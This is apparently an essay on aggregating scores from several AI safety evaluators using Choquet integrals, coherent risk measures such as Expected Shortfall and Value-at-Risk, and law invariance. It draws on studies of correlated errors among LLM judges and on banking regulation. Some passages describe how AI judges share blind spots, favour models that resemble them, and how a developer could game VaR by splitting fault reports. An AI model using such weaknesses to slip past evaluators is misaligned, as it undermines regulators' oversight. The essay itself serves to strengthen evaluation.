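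AI systems that grade other systems don't necessarily share a scale, even when they apply the same criteria. *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) had three models judge the same statements about answers to questions on office documents. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 63.5% of the statements, GPT-5.4 Thinking 53.6%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro 41.7%. Much of the disagreement came from a consistent difference in strictness.

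Such differences in scale can matter as much as redundancy. If evaluator 3 is lenient, and its 0.2 corresponds to 0.4 on the scale of the other two, the Choquet score should be 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.55 instead of 0.45. Correcting for the duplicates lowered the score by 0.083, and correcting for leniency raises it by 0.1. Using expected losses helps because every evaluator then uses the same list of states and the same losses, but it doesn't remove leniency in the probabilities.

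### How redundant AI evaluators are

The example assumes that evaluators 1 and 2 are almost copies. Most of the evidence on whether real evaluators come close to this concerns language models. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on Helm, a public leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Picking at random among the three wrong options would give 33%. For 349 models on a HuggingFace leaderboard, the figure was 42%, against 13% for random picks.

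Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so even models that err independently would agree more often than random picking predicts. Comparing different pairs of models is more informative. Pairs from the same company agreed more in their errors, by about 7 percentage points on HuggingFace and 2 on Helm, and a shared architecture added about 8 points on HuggingFace. More accurate models also had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. A regulator who uses the best model from each developer may therefore get less variety than expected.

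Models that act as judges also make overlapping errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families classify the logical relation between sentences in 1,000 pairs, each labelled by 100 people. The mean correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. A standard formula from survey sampling converts n votes with an average correlation r into n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent votes, which gives 2.18 for this panel. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could not raise that number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

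Choosing judges from different developers barely helped in Kohli's study. The average correlation was about 0.44 within a family and 0.39 across families, and the three most correlated pairs were all from different families. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 judge configurations to check product data for online shops, found a larger difference, with 0.53 within families and 0.34 across. Its panel was worth only about 2.6 independent votes but still beat every individual judge, whereas Kohli's panel at best roughly matched its best member.

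A larger panel adds little. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) reports that 32 judges provided only 1.97 to 2.23 effective votes on similar language tasks, and that another panel of 32 provided 1.68 when judging whether online comments were toxic. The count depends on the goal, and the 32 judges did as well as 2.3 to 3.75 randomly chosen people at reproducing the full spread of human opinion on the language tasks.

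Judges with different designs can still make the same mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared ordinary language models with Jev, a classifier that returns only probabilities for a fixed set of answers. They took 84 of Jev's most confident errors and checked the verdicts of three language models on each. The language models repeated Jev's answer in 96% of cases, compared with an expected 50% if the errors were independent. For a second classifier, the figures were 87% and 48%. Human raters had disagreed on most of the Jev cases that several of them had judged, so some of Jev's "errors" may be defensible.

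There is less evidence on safety judgments. *ShallowDefend* (2026) compared several judges that decided whether attackers had got past a model's safeguards, and found that their verdicts were only moderately correlated. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found contrasting verdicts on the same input, more so for some of the six safety criteria than for others. Neither result measures shared errors, because two judges can disagree often and still miss the same dangerous cases. None of these figures describe organisations such as METR and Apollo Research, whose staff have different methods and access. The figures would be most relevant where two organisations rely on similar models to grade their tests.

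The measured correlations support a smaller correction than the example made, because two models from one family are far from being duplicates. Suppose evaluators 1 and 2 have the within-family correlation from *SynthAVE*, 0.53, and evaluator 3 has the cross-family correlation of 0.34 with each of them. If their errors are equally large and average zero, the weighted mean with the smallest error variance uses weights of about 0.30, 0.30 and 0.39. It gives a score of 0.50, which is closer to the plain mean of 0.533 than to 0.45.

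Turning correlations directly into a capacity can give too much weight to the most alarming score. Suppose all three evaluators have errors correlated at 0.391. None is more redundant than another, so the plain mean is the natural choice. If a regulator instead makes each group's weight proportional to its effective votes, the weights are 0.594 for one evaluator, 0.854 for two and 1 for three. Every pair then has the negative interaction that Marichal asks for, and scores of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.7 combine to 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.854 = 0.627. The rule was meant to correct for overlap, but it gives 59% of the weight to the most alarming score.

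Reweighting evaluators cannot add evidence that they did not gather. Kohli tried several ways of weighting the judges, including some that used the correct answers. The stable methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy independent judges would have achieved. Choosing different evaluators seems more promising. Li and colleagues replaced at most two members of a panel of the most accurate judges, which raised a measure of the panel's diversity by 25% to 56% and its accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. The replacements were individually weaker but overlapped less with the other judges.

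Evaluators can also share weaknesses with the system under test. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, had nine models judge other models' answers without seeing the correct answers. Every judge gave higher scores to models whose errors resembled its own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. A capacity on evaluators can't correct this, because the evaluators' errors overlap with the system's, which can bias all the scores in the same direction.

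### From group weights to a range of weights

The capacity in the three-evaluator example is submodular, so Schmeidler's worst-case result applies with evaluators in place of states. The Choquet score is the highest weighted average of the evaluators' scores, over all weights that total 1 and give no group more than its capacity. The duplicates together can have at most 0.5 and evaluator 3 can have at most 0.5, so the pair and evaluator 3 must each get exactly 0.5. Each duplicate can have between 0.05 and 0.45, and the worst case gives 0.45 to the duplicate with the higher score.

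This justifies the extra caution better than redundancy did. The regulator is sure how much the duplicates should count together but doesn't know which to trust when they differ, so prepares for the worse possibility. A regulator who finds that range of weights too wide can narrow it by lowering the capacity of each duplicate. If each duplicate has a capacity of 0.25, and either one together with evaluator 3 has a capacity of 0.75, the rule becomes the weighted mean.

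When the scores are expected losses, the two uses of the integral are connected, because a weighted average of evaluators' expected losses is the expected loss under the same weighted average of their probability measures. With a submodular capacity on evaluators, the integral is therefore the highest expected loss over a set of these averaged measures. If the capacity is 0.7 for A and 0.6 for B, A's weight can range from 0.4 to 0.7. A has the higher expected loss, so the highest score uses a weight of 0.7 and is 0.7 × 0.071 + 0.3 × 0.052 = 0.0653. Capacities of 0.5 each give the simple average, 0.0615. Capacities of 1 each give 0.071, the result of the *worst-evaluator rule*, which takes the highest of the evaluators' expected losses.

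A Choquet integral never exceeds the highest number it averages, which here is 0.071, so no capacity on evaluators can produce the event-wise worst case of 0.089. A regulator who thinks each evaluator may be right about a different kind of harm has a reason to put the capacity on events. A regulator who thinks some weighted average of the evaluators is right, but is unsure of the weights, should put it on evaluators.

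This worst-case reading requires submodularity. The median isn't submodular, because it gives evaluators 1 and 2 a weight of 0 each but a weight of 1 together. A regulator who chooses the median to guard against one faulty evaluator therefore can't defend the result as the worst case over any set of weights.

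## Coherent risk measures and where they part from Choquet integrals

A worst case over a set of probability measures can also follow from conditions that don't involve capacities. In *Coherent Measures of Risk*, Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999) proposed four properties that a measure of financial risk should have. A score with all four is *coherent*. In the table, X and Y are losses, ρ is the score, and a and c are fixed numbers.

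| Axiom | Condition | Meaning for a safety score |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | If X ≤ Y in every state, then ρ(X) ≤ ρ(Y) | More harm in every state never improves the score |
| Translation invariance | ρ(X + c) = ρ(X) + c | A certain extra harm of 0.05 adds 0.05 to the score |
| Positive homogeneity | ρ(aX) = aρ(X) for a > 0 | Halving every loss halves the score |
| Subadditivity | ρ(X + Y) ≤ ρ(X) + ρ(Y) | Two harms together score no more than the sum of their separate scores |

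Translation invariance and positive homogeneity put the score on the same scale as the losses. A loss that is certain to be 0.05 scores 0.05, so any system that scores 0.05 counts as bad as one that causes a loss of 0.05 every time. Adding 0.05 to a loss of 1 gives a loss above 1, so Guo and colleagues define these scores for all bounded losses and then apply them to losses between 0 and 1.

Dhaene, Laeven and colleagues (2006), in *Can a Coherent Risk Measure be Too Subadditive?*, cite an argument against positive homogeneity by the mathematicians Hans Föllmer and Alexander Schied, who say that risk does not grow in proportion to size, for example because a large holding is hard to sell. This objection matters less for a safety score, because a regulator who thinks that a harm affecting twice as many people is more than twice as bad can record that in the losses themselves.

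Subadditivity lets people work on parts of a problem separately. Suppose one team scores a system's risk from misuse at 0.03 and another scores its risk from accidents at 0.04. Under a subadditive rule, the combined score is at most 0.07, so a regulator can cap it by setting each team a limit, without knowing how misuse and accidents are related.

### The worst case over a set of measures

A score satisfies the four axioms of coherence if and only if it is the highest expected loss over some set of probability measures. Dhaene and colleagues credit the statistician Peter Huber with proving this in 1981 for a finite number of states.

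Every such rule is coherent. It is subadditive because the measure that is worst for the sum of two losses may not be the worst for either one. The highest expected loss of the sum therefore can't exceed the sum of their separate highest expected losses.

To prove the converse, take any coherent score ρ and any loss X. Positive homogeneity and subadditivity make ρ convex, so some linear function equals ρ at X and never exceeds ρ elsewhere. This function is a weighted sum of the losses in each state. If a state's weight were negative, the function would be positive for a loss of −1 in that state and 0 elsewhere, but ρ is at most 0 there by monotonicity. Translation invariance makes the weights total 1, so they are probabilities. Repeating this for every X gives the whole set of measures.

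The axioms don't determine which probability measures go in the set. If the set contains only the average of A and B, the score is 0.0615. If it contains both A and B, the score is 0.071, and if it contains every probability measure, the score is the maximum loss, 1. All three rules are coherent, so a regulator can't use coherence alone to decide whether to average two evaluators or follow the more pessimistic one.

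### Value-at-Risk and Expected Shortfall

*Value-at-Risk* (VaR) for the worst 10% is the smallest number that the loss exceeds with a probability of at most 0.10. *Expected Shortfall* (ES) is the average loss in the worst 10% of cases. Both are Choquet integrals (Kou and Peng, 2014, *On the Measurement of Economic Tail Risk*). The VaR capacity of an event is 1 if the event's probability is above 0.10 and 0 otherwise. The ES capacity of an event is ten times its probability, capped at 1.

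| Layer of loss | Thickness | A: probability | A: VaR capacity | A: ES capacity | B: probability | B: VaR capacity | B: ES capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.20 | 1 | 1 | 0.10 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.1 to 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 1 | 1 | 0.06 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 0.4 to 1 | 0.6 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.4 |
| **Score** | | **0.071** | **0.4** | **0.46** | **0.052** | **0** | **0.52** |

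Expected loss and VaR rank A's report as more worrying, but ES ranks B's higher. A's worst 10% of cases consists of a 0.09 probability of serious harm and a 0.01 probability of severe harm, while B's includes a 0.04 probability of severe harm. VaR does not reflect this difference. B puts the probability of any harm at exactly 0.10, so B's VaR is 0, and it would still be 0 if all of that harm were severe.

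ES is coherent, so it is also a worst case over a set of measures, in this case all those that give no event more than ten times the evaluator's probability. For B, the worst of these assigns 0.4 to severe harm, 0.2 to serious harm and 0.4 to minor harm, which again gives 0.52. ES therefore suits a reader who suspects that an evaluator has underestimated some harms by a factor of up to ten. Allowing for errors this large makes both ES scores much higher than the expected losses.

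The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, bases its market risk rule on ES. *Scenario-based Risk Evaluation* (Wang and Ziegel, 2018) describes the main steps. A bank calculates ES for the worst 2.5% of cases, using the twelve-month period that gives the highest figure. It then takes the simple average of this figure and a second one that allows for no diversification between classes of risk, such as shares and interest rates. Taking a maximum and taking a weighted average both preserve coherence, and Wang and Ziegel show that these two operations are the crucial ones for building coherent scores from several scenarios.

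### Choquet integrals that are not coherent

Guo and colleagues note that a Choquet integral is coherent exactly when its capacity is submodular. To see why subadditivity requires this, take a loss of 1 if event E happens and another loss of 1 if event F happens. Their sum equals a loss of 1 for "E or F" plus a loss of 1 for "E and F". Those last two losses are comonotonic, so the Choquet integral of the sum is ν(E or F) + ν(E and F). By subadditivity, this can't exceed ν(E) + ν(F), so ν must be submodular.

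The event-wise worst case isn't submodular, so its Choquet integral isn't subadditive. Suppose a system causes a privacy harm of 0.5 in the states "minor" and "severe", and a financial harm of 0.5 in the states "serious" and "severe". The two harms score 0.04 and 0.075 separately, which add up to 0.115, but 0.12 together. The excess is small, but it means the combined harm can exceed the sum of the limits even when each harm is within its own limit.

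VaR can violate subadditivity much more badly. Suppose a system has two independent faults, each with a 6% chance of causing a harm of 0.5. Each fault has a VaR of 0 for the worst 10%. The chance that at least one causes harm is 1 − 0.94² = 0.116, so their combined VaR is 0.5. A developer could exploit this by reporting the faults separately. ES is 0.3 for each fault and 0.518 for both together, which is within the 0.6 that subadditivity allows.

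### Coherent rules that are not Choquet integrals

The worst-evaluator rule has the opposite defect. It takes the highest expected loss across evaluators, so it is coherent but not comonotonic additive. We can see this by cutting the loss in the example at 0.4 and having each evaluator score the two layers.

| Part of the loss | A | B | Higher of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.4 | 0.065 | 0.028 | 0.065 |
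| Above 0.4 | 0.006 | 0.024 | 0.024 |
| Sum of the two layers | 0.071 | 0.052 | 0.089 |
| Whole loss, scored at once | 0.071 | 0.052 | 0.071 |

The layers are comonotonic, so a Choquet integral would give the same score whether we score each layer separately and add the results or score the whole at once. The worst-evaluator rule gives 0.089 for the sum of the layers and 0.071 for the whole, because A is more pessimistic about the lower layer and B about the upper one.

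No capacity makes the Choquet integral match the worst-evaluator rule for every loss. For a loss of 1 in a single event and 0 otherwise, the rule gives the higher of the two reported probabilities. A matching capacity would therefore have to assign that higher probability to every event, which makes it the event-wise worst case. The Choquet integral with this capacity gives 0.089 for the whole loss, while the rule gives 0.071.

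Kou, Peng and Heyde (2013), in *External Risk Measures and Basel Accords*, identify the same problem for banks that calculate risk under several scenarios. They write that comonotonic additivity holds "only if a single prior is considered", where a prior is one of the probability measures. Taken literally, that is too strong, because ES is a worst case over many measures and is still comonotonic additive. Additivity depends on whether the set of measures is the core of a submodular capacity, which is true of the set for ES but usually not of a set made up of two disagreeing evaluators' measures.

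*Quantiles under ambiguity and risk sharing* (Liu, Mao and Wang, 2024) shows that the highest VaR over a set of measures is always a Choquet integral. In the example, the higher of the two evaluators' VaRs is 0.4, and applying the definition of VaR to the event-wise worst case gives the same value. The paper also defines an ES for capacities, but the highest ES over several measures generally can't be written as the ES of a capacity. The higher of the two evaluators' ES scores is 0.52, while the ES of the event-wise worst case is 0.1 × 1 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.64.

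Kou and colleagues respond by weakening both requirements, asking for subadditivity only when losses are comonotonic. Full subadditivity and comonotonic additivity each imply this condition. The worst-evaluator rule, VaR and the event-wise worst case all satisfy it. However, a regulator can no longer add up scores for harms that occur in different states, as the two faults did.

### The dispute over subadditivity

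Artzner and colleagues, as quoted by Kou and colleagues, defended subadditivity by saying that "a merger does not create extra risk". Kou and colleagues disagree, citing Barings, the British bank that collapsed in 1995 because of losses at its Singapore unit. They argue that if the unit had been a separate institution, its bankruptcy would not have brought down the whole bank. *Bigger is not Always Safer* adds that mergers can increase deposit insurance payouts and spread failures between banks that lend to each other, and concludes that regulators should reject the subadditivity axiom.

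The Barings argument is made from the owners' point of view. Dhaene and colleagues show that if the total capital and the losses stay the same, owners never do worse by keeping two businesses separate, because the failure of one can't use up the other's capital. For creditors, merging is never worse, because a gain in one business can cover a loss in the other. A safety regulator's position is closer to that of the creditors, because splitting a developer into two companies may protect its shareholders but doesn't reduce the harm its systems do to the public.

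Contagion is a more serious concern, but it is a reason to change the losses rather than reject subadditivity. Subadditivity says that the score of X + Y is at most the sum of the scores of X and Y, so it applies to the combined harm only when that harm is the sum of the two. If two AI systems do more damage together than separately, their joint loss is larger than X + Y and the axiom sets no limit on its score. Evaluators would then have to assess the two systems together.

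Dhaene and colleagues have a different objection, which concerns the capital that a regulator requires insurers to hold. Under a subadditive rule, two insurers that merge may need less capital, and the part of the loss that their capital doesn't cover may grow. In their example, two losses are each uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. They are equal whenever they are above 0.9 and independent otherwise. If capital has to match ES for the worst 15% of cases, each insurer holds 0.925 separately, and the merged company holds 1.8 instead of 1.85. The combined expected uncovered loss rises from about 0.0056 to 0.01.

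Dhaene and colleagues call such a rule "too subadditive" for this reason, but their remedy is compatible with subadditivity. They propose that a merger should not increase the expected uncovered loss plus the cost of capital. VaR at a level that matches the cost of capital meets this condition and minimizes the total. Any subadditive rule that always requires at least as much capital as that VaR also meets the condition. In the example, with capital costing 15%, the total falls from 0.283 to 0.280 after the merger. The objection is also specific to capital, as they say when they suggest the term "solvency capital requirement" in place of "risk measure". A safety score is not a fund for covering losses, so the problem would arise only if a regulator used the score to decide how much insurance a developer must carry.

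Some defenders of VaR reply that it rarely violates subadditivity in practice. Kou and Peng point out that one well-known counterexample disappears above the 98% level, and Kou and colleagues cite simulations in which VaR was subadditive for most practical purposes between 95% and 99%. Those simulations concern asset returns, which vary smoothly, whereas each of the two faults either causes harm or doesn't. For such faults, a stricter level only changes which probabilities of harm produce a violation. At the 95% level, the violation disappears for faults with a 6% chance of harm but appears for faults with a 3% chance.

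### Robustness and checking against outcomes

Kou and colleagues also argue that coherent scores are too fragile for regulation. Coherent scores that depend only on the distribution of losses give the largest losses the most weight, and one corrupted observation can distort them without limit. Yet two banks with the same portfolio should have to hold about the same capital, even if they use different models that can't be distinguished using the data. Kou and colleagues compare this requirement to setting speed limits, which American highway officials recommend placing near the 85th percentile of observed speeds, a figure that different officials can calculate consistently.

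Their alternative is *median shortfall*, the median loss in the worst cases instead of the mean. Median shortfall for the worst 10% of cases equals VaR for the worst 5%. Kou and Peng compared ES and median shortfall at the 99% level for a $1 million portfolio of American shares. Switching from a normal distribution to one with heavier tails raised ES from $23,546 to $27,863, and median shortfall from $22,738 to $25,807.

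Much of this argument depends on losses with no upper limit. On a scale from 0 to 1, one wrong result in 1,000 test runs can change ES for the worst 10% by at most 0.01. VaR can be far less stable. If the chance of the worst harm rises from 10% to 10.1%, VaR can jump from 0 to 1, while ES is 1 in both cases.

Median shortfall also conceals the fourfold disagreement between A and B about severe harm, which is what a safety regulator most needs to know. It is 0.4 for both, so any weighted average of the two values is also 0.4. Kou and Peng reply that ES can also fail to reveal a huge loss. They construct a series of distributions in which the largest loss keeps growing while ES stays the same, but that construction too requires unlimited losses.

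Kou and Peng's other argument is about comparing forecasts with outcomes. A score is *elicitable* if some measure of forecasting error is lowest, on average, for a forecaster who reports the score's true value. Squared error does this for the expected loss, and absolute error for the median. Kou and Peng prove that among Choquet integrals that depend only on the distribution of the loss under one probability measure, only expected loss and VaR are elicitable.

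ES is not elicitable. If the same report minimises the average error under two distributions, it must also do so under any mixture of them. A system that always causes a loss of 0.4 has an ES of 0.4, and so does a system with a 4% chance of the worst harm. But if a coin toss decides which of the two a customer gets, the ES is 0.52 rather than 0.4.

Defenders of ES answer that there is a suitable error measure for VaR and ES reported together. Kou and Peng object that this measure can favour the wrong forecaster. In their example, a bank that understates ES by as much as 45% scores better than a benchmark that reports ES correctly. But the benchmark understates VaR by the same proportion, while the bank reports VaR correctly. When both forecasters report the correct VaR, the one who also reports the true ES has the lower joint error, which weakens the objection.

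Banking regulators use both VaR and ES. According to Liu and colleagues, the Basel Committee replaced VaR with ES for market risk because ES captures extreme losses and diversification better, but VaR is still widely used for credit and operational risk. Fadina, Liu and Wang (2021) give another argument for ES in *A Framework for Measures of Risk under Uncertainty*. They treat the set of plausible probability measures as an input that can change, and derive coherence from other conditions, including one on how the score responds to ambiguity. A regulator who finds those conditions convincing can accept subadditivity without relying on arguments about what happens when banks merge.

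Elicitability matters most where outcomes are plentiful, as for a bank that records a profit or loss every day, but outcomes are scarce for severe harm from AI. In 100 comparable deployments, A would expect one case of severe harm and B would expect four, so it could take years to find out which was closer to the truth, whichever score the regulator used.

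## Law invariance when evaluators hold different probabilities

To calculate expected loss, VaR or ES, an evaluator needs to know only how likely each size of loss is, not which states produce it. These scores are *law invariant*, meaning that two losses with the same distribution always get the same score. *Partial Law Invariance and Risk Measures* (Shen, Van Oosten and Wang, 2024) calls law invariance the fundamental property that makes risk measures applicable in practice, because it connects them to statistics. An evaluator who has recorded the harm in 10,000 simulated deployments can calculate ES from those numbers without modelling how each harm came about.

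Whether two losses have the same distribution depends on the probability measure used, called the *reference measure*. B gives minor harm and severe harm the same probability, 0.04, so swapping their losses cannot change a score that is law invariant under B. The swap leaves B's expected loss at 0.052 but raises A's from 0.071 to 0.107.

A regulator could pick one reference measure, such as the average of A and B. Under law invariance, the regulator would then treat the average's 0.025 probability of severe harm exactly like a known chance. Decision theorists call nearly the same property *probabilistic sophistication*, which the economist Larry Epstein identifies with neutrality towards ambiguity. A person whose choices are law invariant under one measure can't make the typical choices in Ellsberg's urn problem.

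### The uniqueness theorem

Liebrich (2022), in *Are reference measures of law-invariant functionals unique?*, proves that hardly any useful score can be law invariant under both A and B. With such a score, the regulator would not have to choose between A and B.

The theorem applies to *atomless* measures, under which every event with positive probability contains an event with a smaller positive probability. The measures in the four-outcome example are not atomless. A gives all 16 events different probabilities, so no two different losses have the same distribution under A, and law invariance under A imposes no restriction. We can make both measures atomless by supposing that each state also records a random number between 0 and 1, which is independent of the deployment and comes from a source that both evaluators trust. Both evaluators then give probability 0.04 to the event that the number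 is below 0.04, which we call a 4% draw.

Suppose a score is law invariant under two different atomless measures. If the measures assign probability zero to different events, the score is the same for every loss. If they assign probability zero to the same events and the score is monotone, it depends only on the largest and smallest values the loss can take, ignoring events of probability zero. Liebrich first proves the second result for losses that take finitely many values. Extending it to all bounded losses requires that the score never jump upwards in the limit as one loss approaches another. Every monotone, translation-invariant score meets this condition, because changing the loss by at most 0.01 in each state changes the score by at most 0.01.

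The proof uses losses of 1 if an event happens and 0 otherwise, and links events in a chain. Severe harm has probability 0.01 under A and 0.04 under B, so it must score the same as both a 1% draw and a 4% draw, and the two draws therefore have equal scores. Adding just enough of the no-incident states to severe harm creates a larger event with probability 0.04 under A. This event has probability 0.074 under B, so a 4% draw scores the same as a 7.4% draw. Fifteen such steps lead from a 1% draw to one above 99%.

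These steps exist for any two different atomless measures because, by Lyapunov's convexity theorem, the pairs of probabilities the two measures give to events form a convex set. This set contains the diagonal, where the two probabilities are equal, and points on both sides of it, so the chain can always continue.

Amarante, Liebrich and Munari show in *Range convexity* that if a Choquet integral is law invariant under both A and B, and the two measures agree about which events are impossible, then every event that is neither impossible nor certain has the same capacity, α. The score is then α times the largest loss plus (1 − α) times the smallest. Subadditivity requires a submodular capacity, so for two overlapping events that together include every state, the capacities of the union and the overlap, which total 1 + α, can't exceed the capacities of the two events, which total 2α. This forces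 α to be 1, so the only coherent score that is law invariant under both A and B is the maximum loss. It would stay at 1 even if both evaluators cut their probability of severe harm to one in a billion.

A related theorem by the economist Massimo Marinacci, which Amarante and colleagues generalise, covers rules that take a weighted average of the highest and lowest expected losses over a set of measures. Suppose the two weights are unequal and all the measures agree on the probability of at least one event that is neither impossible nor certain. If such a rule is law invariant under an atomless measure, it must be the expected loss under that measure. The worst-evaluator rule puts all the weight on the highest expected loss, and A and B agree on every draw, so the theorem applies. Since A and B differ, the rule is not an expected loss under any single measure and therefore has no reference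 measure. With equal weights, the rule would be law invariant under the average of A and B.

### Recovering the measure behind a score

Some evaluators may report scores without revealing their probabilities. *Eliciting reference measures of law-invariant functionals* (Liebrich and Wang, 2026) studies how to recover the reference measure from the scores alone.

Their main illustration is ES. With ES for the worst 10% of cases, a loss of 1 in a single event scores ten times the event's probability, up to a cap of 1. B would score a loss of 1 in severe harm alone at 0.4, and dividing by ten recovers B's probability of 0.04. Events with a probability above 0.10 have to be split first because of the cap. A would score a loss of 1 in serious harm alone at 1, which suggests a probability of 0.10 instead of 0.14. Using the random number to cut serious harm into two equal halves gives each half a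 score of 0.7 and therefore a probability of 0.07, for the correct total of 0.14.

The general method considers every measure, including those that don't total 1, under which no loss has an expected value above its score. It then finds their least upper bound, the smallest measure that is at least as large as each of them on every event. If the score is law invariant and this bound exists and isn't zero, the bound is a multiple of the reference measure, so it supplies the only candidate to test when law invariance is in doubt.

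Applying the method to the worst-evaluator rule confirms Marinacci's result. The measures that never exceed the rule are the weighted averages of A and B, and their least upper bound gives each outcome the higher of the two reported probabilities. These probabilities are 0.90, 0.05, 0.14 and 0.04, which total 1.13. Dividing them by 1.13 gives the only candidate measure, under which severe harm has a probability of about 0.035. A loss of 1 in severe harm scores 0.04 under the rule, but the same loss on a draw with that probability scores only about 0.035. The two losses have the same distribution under the candidate measure but different scores, so the rule isn't law invariant under any atomless measure.

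This method doesn't work for VaR, which is zero for any loss confined to a small enough event, so Liebrich and Wang develop a separate procedure for it. They also stress that their results are purely theoretical. The method assumes someone knows the score of every possible loss, but a regulator could ask an evaluator about at most a few dozen losses.

### Scenario-based law invariance

Wang and Ziegel replace law invariance with a weaker condition, *scenario-based law invariance*, under which two losses get the same score if they have the same distribution under every measure in a fixed list. The measures can represent economic scenarios or differing opinions about the true probabilities, so the list can include A and B. Swapping the losses for minor and severe harm may now change the score, because it changes the distribution under A.

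Scoring remains practical because the regulator needs only one loss distribution from each evaluator. The evaluators don't have to disclose how they model individual states.

For Choquet integrals, Wang and Ziegel show that the condition holds exactly when the capacity of an event E has the form

ν(E) = g(P₁(E), …, Pₛ(E)),

where P₁ to Pₛ are the evaluators' measures and g is a function that turns their probabilities into one number. The reason is simple. The capacity of E is the score of a loss of 1 if E happens and 0 otherwise, and the evaluators' probabilities for E fully determine the distributions of that loss. Any g that rises from 0 to 1 and never falls when an evaluator's probability goes up gives a valid capacity. Several rules for A and B fit this form, with a and b as their probabilities for an event.

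| Rule | g(a, b) | Score in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Average | (a + b)/2 | 0.0615 |
| Event-wise worst case | The higher of a and b | 0.089 |
| Higher VaR, worst 10% | 1 if a or b exceeds 0.10, otherwise 0 | 0.4 |
| Average ES, worst 10% | 5 × min(a, 0.1) + 5 × min(b, 0.1) | 0.49 |
| Larger of two draws | 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b) | 0.118 |

The last rule draws one loss from A's distribution and another independently from B's, then takes the expected value of the larger. It is both coherent and comonotonic additive, while neither the event-wise worst case nor the worst-evaluator rule is both. But it can exceed the expected loss even when the evaluators agree. If both held B's probabilities, it would give 0.101, nearly twice the expected loss.

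The worst-evaluator rule satisfies scenario-based law invariance too, but it isn't a Choquet integral, so no g represents it.

Each additional evaluator weakens the condition, because fewer pairs of losses match under every measure. If the list contained every probability measure, only identical losses would match, and the condition would exclude nothing. A regulator cannot freely add law invariance under a measure of its own. Liebrich shows that if a Choquet score meets both conditions, then either the evaluators' probabilities always determine the regulator's, as they do when the regulator averages them, or all events that are neither impossible nor certain again have the same capacity. This result assumes that the regulator and the evaluators treat the same events as impossible.

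In Wang and Ziegel's theory, the list of measures is given in advance. *Disappointment concordance and duet expectiles* (2024) starts from axioms about a person's choices and derives a score that depends on exactly two measures. It gives the example of investors who care about an asset's distribution under both their own probabilities and those implicit in market prices. A regulator doesn't need such a derivation, because the evaluators supply the list.

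Fadina and colleagues use a stronger condition, *strong law invariance*, under which a distribution gets the same score whichever measure it comes from. A regulator who adopted it would score identical distributions from A and B the same. That is reasonable if the evaluators are equally reliable. A regulator who discounts B's reports by 0.05 and A's by 0.01 violates the condition, since the same distribution scores worse when B reports it.

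### Partial law invariance

Shen and colleagues keep a single reference measure but limit where law invariance applies. *Partial law invariance* requires equal scores for equally distributed losses only if both losses depend entirely on events whose probabilities are not in doubt. In their example, a firm has enough claims data to know the distribution of its property insurance losses, but only a short price history for a share it holds. The reference measure may give both losses the same distribution, but the firm need not consider them equally risky.

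AI evaluators may similarly agree closely on how often a model writes insecure code, which they can test thousands of times, and still disagree about the probability of sabotage.

Shen and colleagues prove that scenario-based law invariance implies partial law invariance for events that are independent of the ratios between the competing measures. B's probability is four times A's for severe harm and one seventh of A's for serious harm, but these ratios are independent of the random number. Events that depend only on the draw therefore meet this condition, and the evaluators agree on their probabilities.

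Evaluators can agree on the probabilities of two separate harms without agreeing on the probabilities of their total. Suppose everyone accepts that misuse has a 10% chance of causing a harm of 0.5, and that accidents do too, but nobody knows how the two are related. The chance that both happen, for a total harm of 1, could be anything from 0 to 10%. Partial law invariance can therefore apply to each harm but not to the total.

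Partial law invariance helps most with routine failures, where data are plentiful. It does not directly constrain losses outside the agreed events. For A and B, those losses include severe harm. Scenario-based law invariance does cover them, so it is more useful for evaluators who disagree about severe harm.

### Disjoint and overlapping measures

The main obstacle to borrowing from rating theory is that its strongest theorems assume *disjoint* measures, which give all their probability to non-overlapping sets of states. Guo and colleagues chose this setting, with booms and recessions as the separate sets, because it suits credit models and is mathematically tractable. But A and B both give positive probability to all four outcomes, so they overlap completely.

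With disjoint atomless measures, an event can include any share of the boom states and any share of the recession states, so every pair of probabilities from (0, 0) to (1, 1) occurs. Overlapping measures allow fewer pairs. If A gives an event probability 0.50, B must give it a probability between 0.41 and 0.59. The axioms restrict g only at pairs that occur, so they restrict it less when the measures overlap.

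Wang and Ziegel prove that, for any list of measures, ν is a capacity if g is increasing in each argument, and that ν is submodular and the score is coherent if g is also concave in each argument and submodular. For a smooth g, these last two conditions mean that the effect of raising one evaluator's probability never grows as that probability, or another evaluator's, increases.

These conditions are also necessary when the measures are disjoint, but not in general. For example, the event-wise worst case isn't concave, because with b fixed at 0.5, raising a has no effect until a passes 0.5 and then has full effect. But if both evaluators report the same measure, the rule is the expected loss, which is coherent.

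That exception is narrow. The event-wise worst case is incoherent for A and B, as the privacy and financial examples showed, and the same holds for any two different atomless measures. Let E consist of severe harm and a quarter of the serious-harm states, and let F consist of the same quarter and 30% of the no-incident states. Both evaluators give E a probability of 0.045 and F a probability of 0.275, which total 0.32. But the higher of their probabilities is 0.315 for the union and 0.035 for the overlap, which total 0.35, so the capacity isn't submodular. Such events exist whenever two atomless measures differ. The overlap comes from states where A's probability is higher and the rest of each event from states where B's is higher, in amounts that make the differences between the evaluators cancel within each event.

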